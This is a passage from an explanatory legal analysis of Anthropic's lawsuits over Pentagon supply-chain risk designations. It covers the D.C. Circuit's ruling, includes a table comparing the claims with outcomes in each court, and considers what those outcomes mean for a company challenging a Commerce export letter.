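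Anthropic lost its other case, in the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a company 60 days to ask that court for review. The government told the court that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the judges upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that there was a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, as he had in the Esquel case.

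| Anthropic's claim | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit | Available against an export letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government punished it for its speech | Won | Lost | Yes |
| It got no notice or chance to respond | Won | Lost | Yes |
| The Pentagon misapplied the statute or gave poor reasons | Won | Lost | Only if the error is extreme |
| The president had no authority for the government-wide ban | Lost | Not at issue | Yes, but such claims rarely succeed |

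A company fighting an export letter would therefore have fewer legal claims than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. It could not sue merely because Commerce had misread the statute or reasoned badly. Retaliation would also be harder to prove. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in public, and the Pentagon filed its whole record on the public docket. Commerce's letter contained no such attack, and the public has not seen the record behind it.

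The claim about notice looks more useful, since Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply with the June letter. Commerce could reply that a newly discovered jailbreak was urgent, and Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting before giving notice. Courts have also long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, though that answer is weaker for users inside the United States.

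Both cases are unfinished. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order was still before the Ninth Circuit that month, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic could challenge a future export letter in California, its home state, where Lin's reasoning would help if the Ninth Circuit accepts it. Legion sued in Washington, where trial judges have to follow the September ruling.
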